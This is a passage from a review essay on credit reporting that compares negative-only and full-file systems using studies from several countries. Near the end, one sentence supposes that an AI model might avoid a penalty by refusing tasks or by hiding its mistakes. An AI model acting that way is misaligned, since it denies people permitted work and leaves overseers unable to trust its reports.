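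They also reported a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a score ranks people regardless of the cut-off. Zero means the ranking is no better than chance, and one means every future defaulter ranks below everyone else. The negative-only model scored 0.59 and the fuller model 0.76. The negative-only model was already useful, since the tenth of applicants it ranked lowest contained 47 percent of the bad cases, compared with 10 percent by chance. The lowest tenth under the fuller model contained 62 percent.

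Powell, Mylenko and colleagues (2004) worked with the central banks of Argentina, Brazil and Mexico to test data from public credit registries in *Improving credit information, bank regulation, and supervision*. The World Bank published the study, so this evidence does not depend on a company that sells credit reports. *The Structure of Information Sharing and Credit Access* (Turner, Varghese and Walker, 2008) summarizes the Brazilian results. At a 60 percent approval rate, the default rate was 83 percent higher with negative-only records than with full records. At an 80 percent approval rate, it was 30 percent higher, presumably because a lender that accepts more applicants has less use for ranking them.

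At a 60 percent approval rate, negative-only records raised the default rate by 76 percent in the American data, 84 percent in the Australian data and 83 percent in the Brazilian data. These increases are similar even though the countries and definitions of default differed. But all three studies used much the same method, so they could share its faults.

### What the simulations leave out

Lenders use information from application forms as well as credit bureau data, but Barron and Staten left it out of their models. GE Money Australia, a lender, told the ALRC that the results were therefore not directly comparable to actual experience in Australia, where lenders used this information to make up some of the difference. Adding it to both models would probably narrow the gap between them, because an application form can supply some of what a negative-only file lacks but may only repeat what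 a full file already contains.

How much it would narrow depends partly on whether people fill in the forms correctly. In 2005 the bank ANZ checked financial statements from customers who wanted a higher credit limit and found errors or omissions in 24 percent of them. A government review in the state of Victoria noted that lenders could verify an applicant's answers by contacting other lenders, though at greater cost. It argued that a case for fuller reporting would have to show that credit reports were materially better than the information applicants provided. The simulations don't make that comparison. PERC acknowledges that its own approach, modeled on Barron and Staten's, does not account for lenders relying more on application data when they lose other information.

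Rejected applicants pose a different problem because nobody knows whether they would have repaid, just as nobody knows the outcomes of cases that drew no complaint. Turner and colleagues mostly reported results for people whose outcomes they could observe. To include the rest, they used their models to estimate each person's chance of going bad and labeled the person good or bad accordingly. The results changed little, but this is weak reassurance because the researchers were testing the models against many outcomes that the models had supplied.

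### Comparisons between countries

Other studies compare countries with different credit bureaus. In *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults*, Jappelli and Pagano found more bank lending and lower credit risk in countries where lenders share information. They mainly compared sharing with not sharing, so their results support having a credit bureau more than they support any particular kind of credit file. Djankov, McLiesh and Shleifer later studied private credit in 129 countries, and PERC cites their work as evidence that richer credit reporting goes with more lending.

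PERC separated negative-only from full-file bureaus in its analysis of 65 countries. After adjusting for national income and creditors' legal rights, it estimated that a private full-file bureau covering every adult would be associated with additional private-sector lending worth more than 60 percent of GDP. When it excluded the countries with the most lending, such as the United States and the United Kingdom, the estimate fell to 47.5 percent.

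For private negative-only bureaus, the estimate was close to zero but so imprecise that the true association could be as strong as for full-file ones. Public registries with full files showed no clear association with lending either. PERC attributes this to governments setting up public registries to supervise banks rather than to help them lend. That may be right, but it is also possible that private full-file bureaus emerge in countries where consumer lending is already well developed. PERC concedes that comparisons like this can't control for everything that differs between countries, which is also the reason Turner and colleagues give for preferring simulations.

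However, the ALRC cites a study of 27 jurisdictions in Europe and the United States, in which Jentzsch and San José Riestra found no evidence that privacy restrictions greatly hampered information sharing. Advocates credited fuller reporting with cheaper credit cards and lower rates for safer borrowers. The ALRC replies in *Benefits of more comprehensive credit reporting* that many of these changes also happened in countries that had not reformed their credit reporting, including Australia.

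Hong Kong introduced fuller credit reporting in 2002, during a surge in consumer bankruptcies. The Australian credit bureau Veda Advantage told the ALRC that bankruptcies had halved by 2004 and fallen by a further 90 percent by 2006. MasterCard claimed a 27 percent fall in material defaults. The ALRC objected that Hong Kong was also coming out of a recession, which may have been the more important cause.

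Veda's numbers support the objection. A halving followed by a 90 percent fall is a 95 percent fall in bankruptcies, far more than better scoring could plausibly explain. In the simulations, full records cut the default rate by a little under half at 60 percent approval, although defaults are not the same as bankruptcies. Nott (2004) similarly warns in *The Role of Information in Lending* that default rates depend on several economic, legal and regulatory factors, although the report, written for the US Congress, broadly favors sharing credit data.

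### Australian scores after the change

Australia moved to fuller credit reporting during the 2010s, and large-scale sharing of repayment histories began in 2018. *The Impact of the Introduction of Positive Credit Reporting* (Grant, 2019) uses data on 383,221 people who applied for credit between July and October 2018. The credit bureau illion, formerly called Dun & Bradstreet, supplied the data. It had calculated two scores for each person, one under the old reporting rules and one under the new, and calibrated them so that a given score, such as 600, meant the same risk under both.

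Scores rose for 67.5 percent of applicants, by an average of 61 points, and fell for the other 32.5 percent, by an average of 92. Most of the drops were moderate. The largest tenth averaged 407 points, while the rest averaged about 57.

More credit scores can rise than fall even when borrowers as a group are no safer than lenders thought. Suppose 100 people have clean negative-only files, each with a predicted default risk of 5 percent. Payment histories might show that 70 of them have a risk of 2 percent and the other 30 a risk of 12 percent. Predicted risk then falls by 3 percentage points for 70 people and rises by 7 for 30, so the lender should still expect five defaults. Grant agrees that the reform did not change the underlying risk, and treats the wider spread of scores as a sign that lenders can now tell good risks from bad.

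What a borrower gains or loses depends on whether the new score crosses a lender's cut-off. Grant examined three thresholds:

| Threshold | Rose past it | Fell below it |
|---|---|---|
| 480 | 1.47% | 4.50% |
| 600 | 8.02% | 5.27% |
| 720 | 13.58% | 2.45% |

The 600 threshold roughly marks the start of mainstream, or "prime", lending. In a small sample of loan offers, personal loans averaged 16.8 percent interest for scores from 480 to 600 and 12.1 percent for scores from 600 to 720. Grant treats the difference between 8.02 and 5.27 percent as a measure of growth in the number of prime borrowers.

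About 5,600 people rose above 480 and 17,200 fell below it, where applicants are largely shut out of the market. Grant nonetheless describes a net benefit at all three thresholds, by comparing the percentage of people starting below each threshold who rose above it with the percentage starting above who fell below it. At 480 these were 28 and 5 percent, but the first is larger only because so few people started below 480. The reform made credit easier to get for many people in the middle and upper parts of the range, and harder for a smaller group at the bottom.

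Since these data are scores and not repayments, they can't be used to test whether the new scores predict default better. The sample also came early in the transition, mostly covered credit cards and personal loans from larger banks, and included only people with a comprehensive record, so it provides little evidence about people with hardly any history.

There is little later evidence from Australia. The Australian Treasury's *Review of Australia’s Credit Reporting Framework* (2024) reports, based on evidence from the people and organizations consulted, that fuller records have generally improved access to credit. Heidi Richards, the independent reviewer, complains of a "paucity of published data" and writes that companies supplied much of their data in confidence, which limited its use in the report. Australian credit files still omit account balances, and Richards recommends adding them.

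### Interest rates in Brazil

Brazil provides better evidence of cause and effect, but on loan prices rather than the accuracy of predictions. A 2019 legal change let private bureaus sell scores based on repayment histories for about 100 million people. The bureaus first had to notify each person and wait 60 days, during which the person could opt out. In early 2020, lenders could therefore buy new scores for some borrowers but only the old scores, based solely on negative records, for others. The bureaus told the central bank they had sent the notices in no particular order.

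*Private Credit Bureaus and Positive Information Sharing* (Ornelas, Oliveira and Schechtman, 2025), a study by economists at Brazil's central bank, used this gap to compare interest rates on unsecured personal loans. Borrowers whose new score was available for lenders to buy paid rates 3.7 percent lower in relative terms than other borrowers, or 6.7 percentage points lower at an average rate of 182 percent a year. Rates were 8.7 percent lower in the quarter of cases where the new score exceeded the old one by the most, and 1.4 percent higher in the quarter at the other end, where the new score was worse than the old one.

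People whose notices arrived early might have differed from the rest in some way that also affected their interest rates. To check, the economists asked the bureaus to calculate what some borrowers' new scores would have been in August 2019, before any lender could buy them. These scores had no statistically significant effect on the rates borrowers paid that month, which makes it more likely that the later reductions came from lenders seeing the scores.

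Better prediction was probably only one reason the loans became cheaper. A bank already knows how its own customers repay, so it should learn less from a new score about them than about strangers. Yet rates fell by 2.5 percent for existing customers, compared with 5.8 percent for new ones, and the reductions were larger for customers who had been with their bank longer. Ornelas and colleagues attribute much of this to competition, since a bank could no longer charge its good borrowers as much once rival banks could see who they were.

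Brazilian banks could already consult similar repayment data in a public registry if the borrower consented. The private scores were more current, easier to use and available without that consent. The 3.7 percent is therefore the effect of making repayment records easier for lenders to use, and the effect might be larger in a country whose lenders had never seen such records.

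## Lending to people with little or no credit history

Under negative-only reporting, people applying for a first loan have the same clean file as people who have always repaid and people who are deep in debt but not yet late. (Similarly, a product feature that draws no complaints may be reliable or may have no users.) Adding repayment records and balances lets lenders tell these groups apart. That could help first-time applicants by separating them from people deep in debt, or hurt them by separating them from people with a long record of repayment.

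Which of these happens depends partly on who else has a clean file. In this invented example, lenders in two towns each see 100 clean files:

| | Default risk | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable payers | 2% | 60 people | 40 people |
| Newcomers | 8% | 25 people | 25 people |
| People deep in debt but not yet late | 20% | 15 people | 35 people |
| **Average risk of a clean file** | | **6.2%** | **9.8%** |

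A lender in Town A with only negative records would treat each newcomer as a 6.2 percent risk, because that is the average for people with a clean file. With fuller records, it would raise that estimate to the true figure of 8 percent. In Town B, fuller records would lower the estimate from 9.8 percent to 8 percent.

The example leaves out the lenders' incentives. A lender that finds good customers by lending to people with little or no credit history will earn less from them if fuller records let rivals identify them. Hungary, Chile, Brazil and Bosnia have all changed what lenders could see about borrowers, in slightly different ways.

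### Newcomers and people already in debt

Until May 2012, Hungarian banks could check whether an applicant had defaulted, but not how much the applicant owed elsewhere. A new law then added outstanding debts to the credit registry. In *More Data, More Credit*, Briglevics, Karapetyan and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1.6 million checks that the twelve largest lenders ran on applicants between February and October 2012. They counted an application as accepted if the bank lent to the applicant within 90 days of the check.

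About 40 percent of the checks concerned people with neither a default nor a current debt on file. Banks accepted 24.7 percent of these applications before the change and 31.9 percent afterwards. Different people may have applied in the two periods, so the researchers also compared applications by the same person, adjusting for income and bank, which reduced the estimated gain to 0.8 percentage points. Loans to people with no record were also about 8 percent larger after the change.

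Briglevics and colleagues suggest that banks had been assuming a typical amount of hidden debt, and then learned that these applicants had none. That is the situation in Town B. Results for people who did have debts fit this explanation. Their chances of acceptance improved most if they owed little, and were unchanged or lower if they owed 1 million forints (about 3,400 euros), roughly the median debt in the sample.

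The Hungarian law therefore let lenders distinguish newcomers from people deep in debt, which is the change most likely to help newcomers. It did much less to distinguish newcomers from reliable payers, because the registry added what people owed but not their full repayment history. Someone who had paid off every loan before April 2012, when the registry took in existing loans, still appeared to have no record.

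The estimates also have problems. The law applied to every bank at once, so Briglevics and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing applications by the same person is also a problem, because anyone who gets a loan acquires a record and leaves the no-record group. People who appear in that group both before and after May will therefore mostly have failed on their earlier attempt, and that alone would make their later applications look more successful. The estimate for loan size relies on even fewer people, since this method can only use those who received more than one loan while still counting as having no record.

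These problems could easily explain a gain of 0.8 points. But the unadjusted acceptance rate also rose, by 7 points, so showing banks people's debts probably didn't do newcomers much harm.

### How private records pay for first loans

Chile had two kinds of reporting at once. Banks told credit bureaus about each borrower's balance and repayment status. Retailers, which issued credit cards much like the banks' own, reported only defaults. A store customer who paid on time therefore looked to other lenders like someone who had never borrowed. (Chile had also erased many default records in 2012, so some past defaulters looked that way too.)

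*The Effects of Information on Credit Market Competition* (Foley, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019) followed a 10 percent sample of Chilean cardholders from 2014 to 2017. In that sample, 74,080 people got their first card from a retailer and 36,614 from a bank. Retailers, the lenders with negative-only reporting, therefore took on about two-thirds of the first-time cardholders.

The retailers also took on riskier customers than the banks did. Their new customers had lower incomes and were about 10 percentage points more likely to default within a year. Adjusting for age, sex, income and place of residence reduced the gap only to 8.5 points. The retailers set lower credit limits at first but raised them faster for customers who paid. After 15 months, they had raised the limits of their remaining customers by about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent at the banks.

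Foley and colleagues built a two-period model to explain this pattern. In the model, a lender faces a group of strangers. A share θ of them are bad borrowers, who never repay, and the rest are good. The lender earns a return *R* on each peso of credit limit it gives to a good borrower and loses the whole peso on a bad one. Bad borrowers accept any card, but good borrowers turn down a card with a limit below some minimum, *L*, so the lender can't protect itself by starting everyone on a tiny limit.

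If the lender offers cards for one period only, its expected profit per peso of limit is:

(1 − θ)*R* − θ

This is positive only if θ is below *R*/(1 + *R*). With a return of 20 percent, the lender breaks even when one borrower in six is bad.

In the second period, the lender knows which of its customers repaid. It drops the bad borrowers and gives the good ones the largest limit it can offer, *C*. If rival lenders cannot identify those good customers, it keeps the profit from them, so it is willing to lend to strangers as long as:

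*L*[(1 − θ)*R* − θ] + (1 − θ)*RC* ≥ 0

If rivals can identify the good customers, they compete for them until that profit disappears. The second term then falls to zero, and the lender again accepts only groups in which fewer than one borrower in six is bad.

Take 100 strangers, of whom 25 are bad, with a return of 20 percent, a starting limit of 200,000 pesos and a later limit of 400,000:

| | Only the lender knows who repaid | Every lender knows who repaid |
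|---|---|---|
| First period, 75 good borrowers | +3 million | +3 million |
| First period, 25 bad borrowers | −5 million | −5 million |
| Second period, 75 good borrowers | +6 million | 0 |
| **Total (pesos)** | **+4 million** | **−2 million** |

The lender offers these people cards only if it can keep its knowledge of them private. With these numbers, it is worth lending to groups with up to 37.5 percent bad borrowers if that knowledge stays private, compared with 16.7 percent under full sharing. Groups below 16.7 percent get cards under either system, and they do better under full sharing because lenders give them the full limit from the start.

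Negative-only reporting preserves most of the lender's advantage. Rivals can see from a published default which customer to avoid, but the file doesn't show them which customers to poach. Foley and colleagues compare this to a patent, which encourages invention by letting inventors profit from their work for a while.

The model leaves out some things that would weaken the result. For example, it fixes interest rates within each group, but a lender that could charge strangers enough to cover their defaults would have less need of later profits. Chilean retailers charged about one percentage point a month more than banks on new cards, although much of the difference came from differences in how many promotional zero-interest cards each gave out. Borrowers in the model also can't change, so a public record gives them no reason to pay.

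### A retailer sells its cards to a bank

In May 2015 a large Chilean retailer completed the sale of its card business to a bank. Before the sale, other banks could see only which of its 1.8 million cardholders were in default. Afterward, they could also see the credit limits and balances of those who were paying.

Foley and colleagues compared these cardholders with people who had cards from other retailers. About nine months after the sale, other banks had raised the limits of the retailer's customers by 156,000 pesos (about $310) more than they had raised the comparison group's. That was 6.7 percent of the customers' average bank limit before the sale. The card business raised its existing customers' limits by about 30 percent, presumably to keep them.

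The researchers tested whether the new information was responsible by estimating each customer's risk of default twice, from what banks could see before the sale and from what they could see afterwards. Banks raised limits more for customers whose estimated risk had fallen. Other retailers, which had not gained access to the new data, did not raise limits, so it is unlikely that the customers had simply become safer.

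The evidence that good payers gained is therefore fairly strong, but many of them were not thin-file borrowers. The number of banks that the average customer held cards with did not clearly change, so the gains seem to have gone largely to people who already had a bank card.

The average starting limit on the lender's cards for newcomers roughly doubled, from about 200,000 to more than 400,000 pesos. The newcomers who received these cards were about two years younger than before and seemed to have higher incomes, although the income brackets in the data were too broad to show this clearly. They borrowed more but were no more likely to default, and a year later they were more likely to also have cards from other banks. The model predicts all of this if the lender had stopped lending to riskier newcomers.

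But besides changing the reporting rules, the sale gave the card business a new owner, a bank with access to deposits and perhaps a different view of risk. Foley and colleagues accept that the new ownership could explain some of the change in new lending. It doesn't so easily explain why other banks raised their limits, since nothing about those banks had changed.

The study also lacks data on applications. It covers only people who got cards, so it leaves out anyone who lost out, and we have to infer from the cardholders' characteristics that the lender was turning poorer applicants away or no longer seeking them out. About 2,000 people a month still got their first card from this lender after the sale.

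### Small borrowers in Brazil

Brazil's central bank runs a registry that covers only debts above a minimum size. It lowered the minimum in 2012 and again in 2016, and both changes let other lenders see the good records of some small borrowers.

Beck, Behr and Oliveira, in *Information Sharing, Access to Finance, Loan Contract Design, and the Labor Market*, studied firms that the registry began to cover after the earlier change. Risky firms borrowed more, mostly from banks they had not used before. Safer firms paid lower interest rates, mostly because their existing banks charged them less.

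Bonomo and colleagues (2021) studied the 2016 change, which affected individuals. Ornelas and colleagues summarize the results as showing that access to credit improved for the people whose debts the registry began to cover.

This result is encouraging because people with small debts are closer to thin-file borrowers than most of the Chilean cardholders were. But extending the registry to smaller debts revealed only people who had already found a lender, so the result can't show whether lenders became more or less willing to accept applicants with no record at all.

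The results of Brazil's later credit score reform can't show this either. Interest rates fell more for people who were new to their bank, but someone new to a bank can still have years of repayments on file. The Australian scores improved for many younger and poorer applicants, but they covered only people who already had a comprehensive record.

### New clients with a past in Bosnia

Fuller records led to more rejections in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Before July 2009, lenders there shared almost no borrower information. Few used the private data agency, and loan officers sometimes gave competitors false information. Then the central bank made every lender report both defaults and outstanding loans to a public registry. Because lenders went from sharing almost no records to sharing full ones, this case can't show what repayment records add to a negative-only system.

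For *Information Sharing in a Competitive Microcredit Market*, De Haas, Millone and Bos (2020) had access to every application and loan at EKI, which makes small loans mainly to people running their own businesses. EKI rejected 8.8 percent of applications before the registry and 16.4 percent afterwards. Adjusted for applicant and loan characteristics, the chance of rejection rose by about 7 percentage points for returning clients and 11 for new ones.

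Repayment also improved. Among new clients, 89 percent of those who borrowed in the year before the registry got through their first twelve months without falling more than 30 days behind, compared with 97 percent of those who borrowed in the year after. In a model that adjusts for differences between borrowers, the fall in defaults is much smaller, at 2.8 percentage points for new clients and 2 points for returning ones.

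The change came during a global financial crisis, which might have made any lender more cautious. But EKI's loan officers had to record why they rejected each application, and they began citing information from the registry as soon as they had it. When the researchers reran their analysis as if the registry had started one or two quarters earlier, most of the effects disappeared.

The recorded reasons also help show which new clients lost out. Among new clients, rejections for past defaults elsewhere rose by 4.7 percentage points and those for existing debts elsewhere by 3.8 points. Rejections based on EKI's own information did not change.

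"New" here means new to EKI. Someone who had never borrowed would have had no defaults or debts in the registry, so the additional people rejected must have already borrowed elsewhere. Some of them had previously passed as first-time borrowers. De Haas and colleagues don't report results for people with no credit history, but their data give little reason to think that EKI rejected more of these people.

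The new clients EKI did accept got loans that were about 8 percent smaller and slightly more expensive than before the registry opened. But if they repaid, their terms improved faster than those of earlier clients had. By the third loan they were borrowing 12.4 percent more than comparable clients before the registry, at a price 3.6 percent lower. De Haas and colleagues suggest that good clients could now prove themselves to rival lenders, so EKI had to offer them better terms. If so, EKI, like the lender in the Chilean model, could no longer count on profits from loyal customers to make up for losses on new ones.

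### Thin files in a full-file country

Even with full-file reporting, some people don't have a usable credit file. Kambara and Luce estimate that about one American adult in eight had no credit record or an unscorable one in December 2020. Most of these people had a file, but it contained too little information to score.

In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores predict default less accurately for low-income and minority borrowers in the United States, mainly because these borrowers' files contain less information. Poorly fitted scoring models contributed much less. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would remove about half of the gap in mortgage approval rates between disadvantaged groups and other applicants.

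An imprecise score hurts good borrowers in a group that lenders consider risky. Suppose half of a group has a default risk of 2 percent and the other half a risk of 14 percent, and a lender accepts anyone below 6 percent. If the lender can't tell them apart, it sees an average risk of 8 percent and rejects them all. With precise scores, it would accept the safer half. A lender with a limit of 10 percent would accept everyone when the scores are imprecise, but only the safer half when they are precise.

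Many people with thin files make regular payments to companies that don't report them. American phone companies usually report an account only once it has gone unpaid, often by passing it to a debt collector. Someone who never borrows may therefore pay a phone bill for ten years without having a credit file, then leave one bill unpaid and get a file that contains only that debt in collection. For these people, reporting is in effect negative-only, even though the United States has full-file reporting.

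The phone company has little reason to change this. Threatening to report an unpaid bill may get it paid, but the company earns nothing directly by reporting paid bills. Full reporting would give reliable customers a credit record without their having to borrow first. It could also hurt customers who often pay a few weeks late, because the company doesn't currently report those late payments to a bureau.

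### What decides whether newcomers gain

The effect of better information on newcomers depends on how lenders treated clean files before the reform. Lenders that approved everyone with a clean file can only start refusing some newcomers, while those that refused most such people can only start approving more. Hungarian banks had been refusing three-quarters of applicants with no record, so those applicants had little to lose.

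Bosnia was closer to the opposite case. Around the time the registry opened, another Bosnian lender encouraged randomly chosen loan officers to accept somewhat poorer and riskier clients as part of an experiment. These clients defaulted about three times as often as the lender's usual ones. De Haas and colleagues conclude that lenders had already reached nearly everyone who was likely to repay. In such a market, some of the loans that disappear after a reform would have left the borrower worse off, so a fall in approvals is not necessarily bad for newcomers as a group. The economics site VoxEU reports anecdotally that approvals also fell sharply in the United Arab Emirates after a new registry opened in 2014.

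Debt records let lenders distinguish newcomers from the riskiest people with clean files, and records of years of on-time payments let them distinguish newcomers from the safest. Most full-file reforms reveal both, so their effect on newcomers depends on which group was larger. None of these studies directly measures the groups' relative sizes.

Competition can strengthen the effect in either direction. Hungarians who applied to a bank where they had no debt got loans about 14 percent larger after the reform if they lived in a region with many bank branches, but those in other regions saw no clear increase. In an earlier version of their Bosnian study, *Show me Yours and I'll Show you Mine*, de Haas, Bos and Millone found that rejections rose most where lenders competed hardest. Borrowing from several lenders at once was probably most common there, so loan officers had more undisclosed loans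 to discover.

The Chilean argument about private knowledge applies only where someone profits by finding good borrowers before rivals do. It doesn't apply to a company reading complaints about its own AI assistant, because the company has no competing reader to hide the assistant's successes from. The company still faces the pooling problem, because it cannot tell a reliable new feature from an unused one. A shared registry of AI agents from many developers would be more like the Chilean card market. If businesses had to publish which unknown agents worked well when they tried them, they might leave the testing to others.

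Full records may make a first loan smaller, more expensive or harder to get but still leave the borrower better off by the third loan, as seems to have happened in Bosnia. People who can't get a first loan don't benefit from this later improvement unless something else, such as a phone bill, can start their record.

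## What default records do well: repayment incentives and the cost of erasing them

Leaving on-time payments out of credit files makes it harder for lenders to predict who will default, but it may also give borrowers a stronger reason to pay. According to the 1949 manual of the National Retail Credit Association, an American trade body, people who know a bureau records how they pay their bills are "naturally more careful". Padilla and Pagano (1999) quote the manual in *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* and argue that a file containing only defaults can deter default better than one that also shows which borrowers are good.

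### How a default brands a borrower

In Padilla and Pagano's model, entrepreneurs borrow twice from one of two competing banks, each time for a new project. Some entrepreneurs are capable and the rest always fail. Before borrowing, the capable ones choose how hard to work. Working harder is a greater burden but makes success more likely. An entrepreneur whose project fails has no money to repay the loan and defaults.

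At first neither bank can tell which borrowers are capable. By the second loan, each bank has learned this about its own customers, but it knows about its rival's customers only what the rival reports.

Suppose 90 of 100 entrepreneurs are capable and their projects succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other 10 always fail. After the first loans, 72 people have repaid and 28 have defaulted, including 18 who are capable but unlucky. If the banks report defaults, a rival bank can work out that a defaulter has a 64 percent chance of being capable, and so a 51 percent chance of repaying another loan. To break even, it would have to ask for 194 pesos back on every 100 it lent (assuming the money costs it nothing). Anyone who repaid must be capable, so the rival would ask that person for only 125.

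The defaulter's own bank knows which defaulters are capable, but it can still charge them just under 194, because no rival will offer less. These are the repayments due from a capable borrower on each loan of 100:

| What banks report | First loan | Second loan, after repaying | Second loan, after defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 125 | 139 | 139 |
| Defaults only | 125 | 125 | 194 |
| Who is capable | 139 | 125 | 125 |

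The expected total is 264 under all three rules. But the price of the second loan depends on what happened to the first only when banks report defaults and nothing else. Under that rule, a default on the first loan adds 69 to what the borrower owes on the second. The borrower pays this only if the second project succeeds, so the expected penalty is 56. Capable borrowers work harder to avoid it, defaults become rarer, and interest rates fall.

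If banks report which borrowers are capable as well as which have defaulted, rival banks dismiss a capable borrower's default as bad luck. The default then doesn't make the borrower's next loan more expensive, so borrowers put in only as much effort as they would if banks reported nothing.

### What the argument assumes

This result depends on how banks compete. In the model, they compete so hard for new customers that they make no profit overall, and revealing who is capable only moves interest from the second loan to the first. Padilla and Pagano had reached the opposite conclusion in 1997, in a model where banks know more than their rivals from the start and overcharge their customers. Revealing good borrowers there lets rivals bid for them, so the borrowers keep more of what they earn and try harder.

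In the model, banks report a fixed trait that determines how risky the borrower is, whereas a full-file bureau mostly adds evidence of conduct. Two years of on-time payments might soften a lender's view of a later default, but the lender wouldn't ignore it. Full-file reporting should therefore weaken the deterrent less than reporting the trait does in the model.

Everyone in the lending model takes a first loan, so a clean file always belongs to someone who repaid. In a real negative-only system, a clean file may belong to a newcomer or to someone deep in debt. Lenders will then offer people with clean files worse terms, closer to those defaulters get, so a default costs borrowers less. Borrowers in the lending model can avoid a recorded default only by making more effort, but an AI model may also learn to avoid a penalty by refusing or by hiding its mistakes.

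The deterrent can also be so strong that borrowers spend more on avoiding default than the avoided defaults are worth. To weaken it, Padilla and Pagano propose that banks reveal the ability of a randomly chosen share of capable borrowers, so that some defaults carry no penalty.

Default records also have practical advantages. A missed payment is easier to verify than a judgment of someone's ability. Lenders also lose little by reporting bad customers, whereas reporting good ones encourages rivals to poach them. Padilla and Pagano cite a survey that found credit bureaus shared defaults in all 30 countries with credit bureaus, but shared other information about borrowers in only 18.

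### Warning borrowers in China

In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and colleagues (2022) tested whether people repay more often when they know that other lenders will find out whether they did. In April 2017 they ran two experiments with new customers of Quant Group, a Chinese online lending platform. The average loan was about 3,000 yuan ($450), at 6.8 percent a month including fees. The lender already reported to the central bank's credit registry but disclosed this only in the contract's small print.

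In one experiment, 1,464 people who had just taken out a loan received a text message confirming the transfer. For 332 of them, selected at random, the message added that their repayment or default would go to the registry. Of those who got the warning, 5.1 percent fell two months behind, compared with 11.4 percent of the rest. The other experiment put the warning in the message approving the loan, before people had decided whether to take it. Among those who then borrowed, 7.7 percent of people who got the warning defaulted, compared with 11.6 percent of those who didn't.

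After adjusting for differences between borrowers and loans, Liao and colleagues estimated that warnings reduced defaults by 7 percentage points when sent after the loan and 3.7 points when sent before it. (Their 2021 draft gave 5.9 instead of 7.) These estimates are imprecise because only about 17 of the 332 warned borrowers defaulted. Based on the raw default rates, the true reduction could plausibly be 3 to 9 points for warnings sent after the loan and 1 to 6.5 points for those sent before it. Even the smallest of these reductions would be worthwhile, since the warning is only one sentence in a text message.

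The warning also made people an estimated 4.1 points more likely to accept the loan, whereas a pure threat should have put some of them off. Liao and colleagues suggest that borrowers expected a good record to help them get cheaper credit elsewhere. Because the message said that both repayment and default would be reported to the registry, the experiments can't separate how much of the improvement came from fear of a bad record rather than hope of a good one.

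### A secret credit bureau in Guatemala

The Guatemalan microfinance lender Genesis Empresarial began using a credit bureau without telling its customers. Its 39 branches joined at different times between March 2002 and January 2003, and none of the 184 clients surveyed in 2003 knew that lenders were sharing information. For *The Supply and Demand Side Impacts of Credit Market Information* (2006), de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet arranged in 2004 for trainers to explain the bureau to randomly selected borrowing groups in seven branches. They could therefore study the effect of the lender gaining information separately from the effect of borrowers finding out.

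The bureau couldn't deter anyone while it was secret, but it still helped Genesis choose customers. The share of individual borrowers who ran up significant late fees on a first loan fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 23 percent. Luoto, McIntosh and Wydick (2007), in *Credit Information Systems in Less Developed Countries*, attribute a fall of about 2 percentage points in Genesis's overall arrears to better screening.

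The training seems to have improved repayment only in groups of three to five people who were jointly responsible for a loan. Among these groups, 10 percent of those selected for training were late with the final payment on their current loan, compared with 28 percent of the others. Much of that gap probably existed before the training, because the selected groups were already more reliable. When de Janvry and colleagues compared groups with their own earlier records, they found that serious delinquency fell by 6.5 percentage points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. In groups of around 30 people, delinquency did not change.

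Small groups also became more selective about their members, and more women left. De Janvry and colleagues suggest that the groups pushed out members with repayment problems, but their regressions show no significant link between the share of women in a group and late payment. In the large groups, members used their newly discovered reputations to borrow elsewhere, and less experienced members may have fallen behind on payments more often as a result.

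As in China, the trainers described both the rewards of a good record and the dangers of a bad one, and the bureau recorded debts as well as late payments. The two studies support the idea that people repay more reliably when they know someone is keeping a record, although the Guatemalan evidence is weak. Neither study compared a negative-only record with a full-file one, so the claim that revealing good borrowers weakens the deterrent still rests on theory.

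### Chile erases its default records

Lenders lose information when default records are erased, whether or not the records deter anyone from defaulting. In February 2012, a Chilean law barred credit bureaus from reporting existing defaults for anyone with less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total defaults. It cleared the files of 2.8 million people, or 21 percent of adults. Banks could still see these people's defaults at other banks through their regulator, but not their unpaid store cards or utility bills.

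Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, trained two models to predict bank defaults, one with the deleted records and one without. Removing the records raised the predicted risk of 61 percent of the bank borrowers they studied, mostly people with no default on file. Lenders could no longer tell these people from defaulters whose records had been deleted.

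In the six months after the deletion, defaulters' new borrowing rose by 46 percent relative to that of non-defaulters. This figure can't show whether lending rose overall, because the gap also widens when non-defaulters borrow less. Liberman and colleagues therefore compared both the winners and the losers with people whose predicted risk had changed by less than 15 percent:

| Change in predicted risk | People | Change in new borrowing | Total (pesos) |
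|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by 15% or more | 608,000 | +11.8% | +10 billion |
| Rose by 15% or more | 2.1 million | −6.4% | −30 billion |
| **Both groups** | **2.7 million** | **−3.5%** | **−20 billion** |

The net loss was about $40 million of lending in six months. Each winner gained slightly more than each loser lost, but there were more than three times as many losers. Poorer borrowers lost the most in proportion to their borrowing, because they looked most like the people the law was meant to help, except that they had not defaulted. The typical interest rate on small consumer loans also rose, from 26 to about 31 percent, while rates on large loans did not.

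These totals assume that the deletion did not affect the comparison group. Liberman and colleagues tested this assumption on people in that group whose defaults were close to the 2.5 million peso limit. Those whose records were erased borrowed no more than those whose records remained. This supports the assumption, but only for people with large defaults.

They also estimate that the deletion increased by 66 percent the economic losses caused by lenders' inability to price risk accurately. This figure is less certain than the fall in lending because it relies on estimates of how lenders' costs respond to the amount they lend, which are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The loss would also shrink or disappear if lenders had been charging risky borrowers much higher markups than safe ones. And the calculation leaves out the deletion's benefits beyond borrowing, such as better chances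 of getting a job where employers check credit files.

Because the law erased defaults that had already happened, the study can't show whether people repay less when they expect forgiveness. Chile had passed a similar law in 2002, so some borrowers may have come to expect another. Within three years of the 2012 deletion, the number of people with a reported default had nearly returned to its old level.

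### Time limits on bad records

Nonetheless, Liberman and colleagues cite a finding that in 2007 more than 90 percent of countries with credit bureaus erased defaults after a set period. The Chinese registry kept a default for five years if the borrower had repaid it in full, and kept ordinary repayments for two years. Guatemalan law let the bureau keep any kind of data for only two years.

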